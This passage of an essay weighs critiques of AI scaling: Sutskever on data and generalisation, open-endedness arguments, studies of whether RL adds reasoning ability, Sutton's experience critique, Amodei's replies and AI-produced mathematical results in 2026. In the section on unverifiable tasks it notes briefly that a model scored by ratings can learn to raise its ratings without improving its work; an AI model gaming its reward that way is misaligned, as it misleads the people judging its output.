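For a while, scaling seemed to have stalled early. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* quotes a Reuters report from late 2024 that major labs had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to beat GPT-4, which was then nearly two years old. Sutskever told Reuters, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

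In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a bigger model with more pretraining. The extra pretraining still helped, and GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o both at predicting text and in general capability. But o1 had already improved on GPT-4o by more, through RL and long reasoning, so many users struggled to see what they were getting for GPT-4.5's high price.

Companies probably scaled up RL first because it required much less additional compute than scaling up pretraining. Suppose RL takes 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Ten times as much RL then raises total compute by about a third, while ten times as much pretraining raises it nearly tenfold. Any company with limited GPUs would therefore choose RL first, whether or not it was short of text. By November 2025, Sutskever was hearing that companies used more compute for RL than for pretraining, though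 he said his source was Twitter posts.

So the GPT-4.5 episode is weak evidence for a data wall, and pretraining soon recovered. Sutskever himself said that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining for Gemini. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the pretraining scaling laws had held up and pretraining was "continuing to give us gains". OpenAI's loss curve has also fallen much faster since early 2026.

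It is hard to say whether Sutskever was wrong, because his prediction was vague. He said pretraining would end "as we know it", and a company that now pretrains on repeated and generated text has arguably changed the method. But anyone who took "peak data" to mean that pretraining would stop improving by 2026 was mistaken.

### Sutskever's other objection

Sutskever raised his second objection in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies loved scaling because they knew that more data and compute would give them a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. Now, he said, compute is so large that the field is back to research, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase would certainly make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform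 everything.

He still said that data is finite, but his main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

To explain it, Sutskever imagined two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed with him that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every programming problem ever set and then generate more. He suspected that developers made the problem worse by designing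 RL tasks with public tests in mind.

Sutskever accepted that evolution may give people a head start in sight and movement, which might explain how a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. But our ancestors didn't write code or do algebra, so he took people's skill at learning these as a sign that they have a better way of learning, which researchers could in principle discover. He allowed that neurons might do more computation than we think, which would make this harder. He said he had ideas about how this better way works but wouldn't discuss them.

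The data claim and the generalisation claim need different evidence. If a shortage of text were the only problem, a large new source of good data would fix it. If models generalise badly, new data would improve them, but they would still need vastly more examples than a person does and would still fail in situations their training didn't cover. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would hardly be limited by the supply of text, since nobody reads trillions of words. The generalisation claim is therefore the more serious one for scaling advocates. Amodei accepts that there is a puzzle about learning efficiency but guesses that it doesn't matter.

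Sutskever's evidence for it is thin, however. The students are an analogy, and the bug story is an anecdote about 2025 models. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can go well beyond the problems they practised on. But the first student might win prizes in the subject he practised for 10,000 hours, so success in mathematics doesn't settle how well learning carries over to other kinds of work.

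Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and reports of the interview presented this as the end of scaling. But his next sentence was that the models would continue to improve without being "it". By "it" he meant a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result, which he expected in 5 to 20 years. On 28 November he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder (2025) describes this as walking back his comments, though it partly repeats what he had told Patel.

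In 2026, Sutskever started to scale up his own lab's research. Nvidia (2026) announced on 27 July that it was investing in the lab, SSI, and that its chips would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he says the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

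This is consistent with what he told Patel. He said that showing a new idea works takes only modest compute (AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create in 2012, ran on two GPUs), but that the best possible system needs much more. He still agrees with scaling advocates that scale is necessary, but he doesn't think the present recipe is enough. Outsiders can't yet judge his alternative, because SSI had released no notable model or paper by the time of the Nvidia deal. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported only that one might be on its way.

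## Does superhuman ability need something that a fixed objective cannot supply?

Sutskever won't say what he thinks current methods lack, but other critics of scaling are more specific. A team at Google DeepMind says that superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning it can keep producing things an observer finds both new and learnable. Sutton says that it must learn from the consequences of its own actions. Both arguments are serious objections to relying on pretraining alone to reach superhuman AI, but much weaker objections to using a fixed scoring rule.

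### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts, such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game. The observer learns from the artefacts so far and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t, and let E be the average over chance. An open-ended system meets two conditions:

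- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, it will always encounter something harder to predict later. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always helps the observer predict the rest. A television showing random static isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer knows that every pattern of dots is equally likely, it has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the series stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

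Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended, because an observer could learn the same patterns the model learned, and the model would then produce nothing new to that observer. They accept that people can't hold the whole internet in memory, so a language model may go on surprising us. They also mention two ways around this limit. Companies retrain their models on new data, so the dataset isn't really fixed, and a model might combine ideas in its context in an open-ended way if something outside it could check the results.

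Hughes and colleagues expected progress from scaling on passively collected data to "soon plateau", short of superhuman AI. One reason was the shortage of text. The other was that discovery depends on trying something, seeing what happens and adapting, and people seldom write all of that down. They claim only that nobody could efficiently collect a sufficient dataset in advance, not that such a dataset is impossible. Pretraining was still improving in 2026, but companies now add generated data and retrain often, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction.

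It is less clear that superhuman AI has to be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues reason that people accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention, so an AI that outdoes people at a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too. That is plausible if invention is one of the tasks. But the novelty condition requires a system to keep producing new things indefinitely, and an AI that made a century's worth of discoveries and then stopped would still be superhuman by most people's standards. (Hughes and colleagues do allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon.) The definition also depends on the observer. If an AI's work became too advanced for people to follow, the AI would stop being open-ended for us without becoming less capable.

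### AlphaGo and its unchanging reward

Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as one of their own examples of an open-ended system. They treat the successive versions of AlphaGo during training as the artefacts. These versions were novel because they made winning moves that professionals would rarely have considered. People who studied AlphaGo's play got better at beating it, so the versions were also learnable. Later versions could still defeat those people.

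AlphaGo's reward for winning stayed the same throughout training, but its data changed. It played against itself, so each improvement gave it a stronger opponent and new positions to learn from. A fixed scoring rule is therefore compatible with open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it, and their argument applies to fixed data rather than fixed objectives. They list reinforcement learning (RL) first among their four suggested routes to open-ended AI, followed by self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary algorithms.

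They still think AlphaGo falls short because it can only play Go. Self-play of this kind can't produce science or technology that combines insights from different fields. The rules of the game keep the search manageable, and people care about the results largely because people invented the game.

A language model solving maths problems has no opponent that improves along with it, so harder problems have to come from somewhere else. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its gains in ability began to level off after about a month. The agent generalised more widely when its developers enlarged it and gave it more tasks, as scaling advocates would recommend. But AdA also shows that an agent can quickly exhaust even 25 billion tasks if they are too similar.

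### Does RL add abilities?

AlphaGo found strategies that no person had taught it. If RL also lets language models find new strategies, it could take them well beyond their training text. If it only makes them more reliable at what they could already do, pretraining limits how capable they can become.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on open models with up to 32 billion weights. They compared each model before and after RL using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This measures reliability when k is 1, but with hundreds of attempts it comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

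The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts in maths, coding and visual reasoning. On one maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

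A made-up case shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average first-attempt success rate rises from 1% to 45%, but the expected share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 very hard questions and found at least one properly reasoned attempt for 24 of the questions. They also found that training on reasoning written by a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

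*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, reached the opposite conclusion about RL. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarise such work in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as showing that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Yue and colleagues described RL as researchers then practised it and left open whether much more RL would change the outcome.

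Cai and colleagues' experiments partly support both sides. They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on competition maths. Ordinary RL changed the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by −0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the problems on which every attempt fails, because RL learns nothing from those. They therefore found problems at the edge of each model's ability, gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and continued with ordinary RL. After three rounds of this, the average share solved was 9.8 points higher than it had been originally.

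It took very few examples to get past the limit, but the new ideas came from the teacher. This doesn't explain how the most advanced model could improve, since it has no better model to learn from. Its examples might come from people or from its own rare successes after a very long search.

The distinction between ability and reliability also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, which is practically never. If RL raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time, producing a new proof from steps it could already do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point, noting that even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer. So even if RL only improves reliability, that doesn't limit the model to human-level performance.

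### Sutton's objection

Scaling advocates often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton thinks they are scaling the wrong thing. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he objected that language models imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. A model that reads about hot stoves, for example, learns what people write about them without getting the feedback a child gets from touching one.

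In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that new agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, later said that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, "which is how it can learn for itself to solve problems" (Physics World).

This describes pretraining well, but in RL a language model acts and is scored on what it does. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the start of their new era to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned from a program that checks proofs, so its scoring rule was as fixed as AlphaGo's. The main example of learning from experience is therefore also an example of what scaling advocates call RL with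 verifiable rewards.

Sutton's objection still applies after training, because a released model's weights normally stay fixed however many mistakes it makes in use. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the two researchers' view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. If they are right, no collection of exercises will be broad enough, and AI must go on learning while it works. Sutton still credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

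In February 2026, Patel put a version of the objection to Amodei, saying that anything with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-made exercises to learn to use Excel. Amodei replied that the comparison is unfair, because a language model starts from random weights, while evolution has already shaped the human brain. He places training somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. He places in-context learning, where a model learns from the text it is given, somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, training needs trillions of tokens partly because it has to replace evolution.

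Amodei described an early model that showed a skill nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, the model continued the pattern by doing a rough linear regression. He told Patel that with a million tokens of context, models are already very good at learning and adapting.

The comparison with evolution explains why training is so expensive, but it doesn't show that the trained model can learn like an experienced employee. It also does little to answer Sutskever's point that evolution can't have prepared us for algebra or code. What a model learns in its context is lost when the session ends, unless it keeps notes or developers train it on the record of the session. Amodei's reply is strongest for tasks that fit within a long context and weakest for jobs that people take years to master.

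### Tasks that nobody can verify

Amodei himself has some doubt about tasks without a verifiable reward. He left a 10% chance that his "country of geniuses" won't arrive within ten years. About half of that was for disruption, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories. The other half was for the possibility that models master every task that can be checked but carry over only part of that skill to other tasks.

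Patel thought this emphasis on checking suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get good both at work that can be checked and at work that can't. Amodei answered that he is almost sure because Anthropic already sees such generalisation.

His three examples are hard to check for different reasons. A plan for a Mars mission has a clear test, but the test takes years and is very expensive. A discovery like CRISPR can be tested in a laboratory, but nobody could have written the scoring rule before knowing what to look for. A novel has no agreed test. Better simulators and automated laboratories might turn much of the first two into ordinary RL tasks. For novels, developers have to rely on ratings from humans or another AI, and a model can learn to raise its ratings without writing better novels.

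### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics, by contrast, has an advantage because a proof checker works just as well on an open problem as on a homework problem. Lean, a language for formal proofs, needs only the statement of the theorem and the proposed proof, and it rejects any step that doesn't follow. Epoch AI has also collected open problems for which a program can check a proposed solution.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved with internal Claude models in November. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes djbinder's figures, which show that AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of the top 300 open problems in 2026, while people working alone resolved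 seven. It puts the progress of the last six months at 25 years' worth of research.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a good case because people had so little to do with the discovery. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Computer scientists widely assumed that any method would need exponential time, with an exponent that grows in proportion to n. With no human input, an internal Claude model used 14 million output tokens to find an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

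How much this supports scaling advocates depends partly on how the companies trained these models. Models at this level go through both pretraining and RL, but Anthropic calls the 3-SAT system only "an internal Claude research model" and doesn't describe its training. An unpublished technique may have helped, though no one has pointed to an ingredient that falls outside Amodei's 2017 list. His view also implies that progress should be fastest in mathematics.

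People mostly chose the problems that OpenAI's model worked on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI published 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of everything it was given. It needed little help, as a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But mathematicians had already posed the questions. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the curator of a list of Paul Erdős's problems had to work out what some of the vaguer ones meant.

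The proofs can't be copies, because there were no earlier proofs to copy, but they do reuse known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative, and added that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks each. Finding counterexamples might take more searching than insight, but they made up only 21% of OpenAI's results by Leech and colleagues' count.

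This looks much like the exception Hughes and colleagues allowed, in which a model combines ideas in its context and an external check picks out the valid ones. It meets their novelty condition, at least for now. Learnability is less certain. Hexagon, the site that published the 3-SAT paper, labels it as having human understanding of "some parts". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers, if and when they understand them.

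With fixed scoring rules, language models can surpass the best human performance on problems that mattered to experts, and in far more than one game. A narrow version of the objection to fixed objectives has therefore failed. A broader version remains, because much of science consists of judging whether a question is worth asking or whether a new concept will be useful, and a proof checker can't do that.

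### Hassabis's 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed testing this by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Much of the material was already available. Physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory.

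The instructions would matter a great deal. If researchers asked the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they would have chosen the question for it, as OpenAI did with its 4,000 problems. Asking it what was wrong with physics would be a much harder test. The researchers would have to keep later knowledge out of the RL tasks as well as the text, since someone who knows the answer could easily design tasks that lead towards it.

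A clear success would be strong evidence against Hughes and colleagues' doubts about fixed datasets, but a failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the model might have failed just because it had too little training data.
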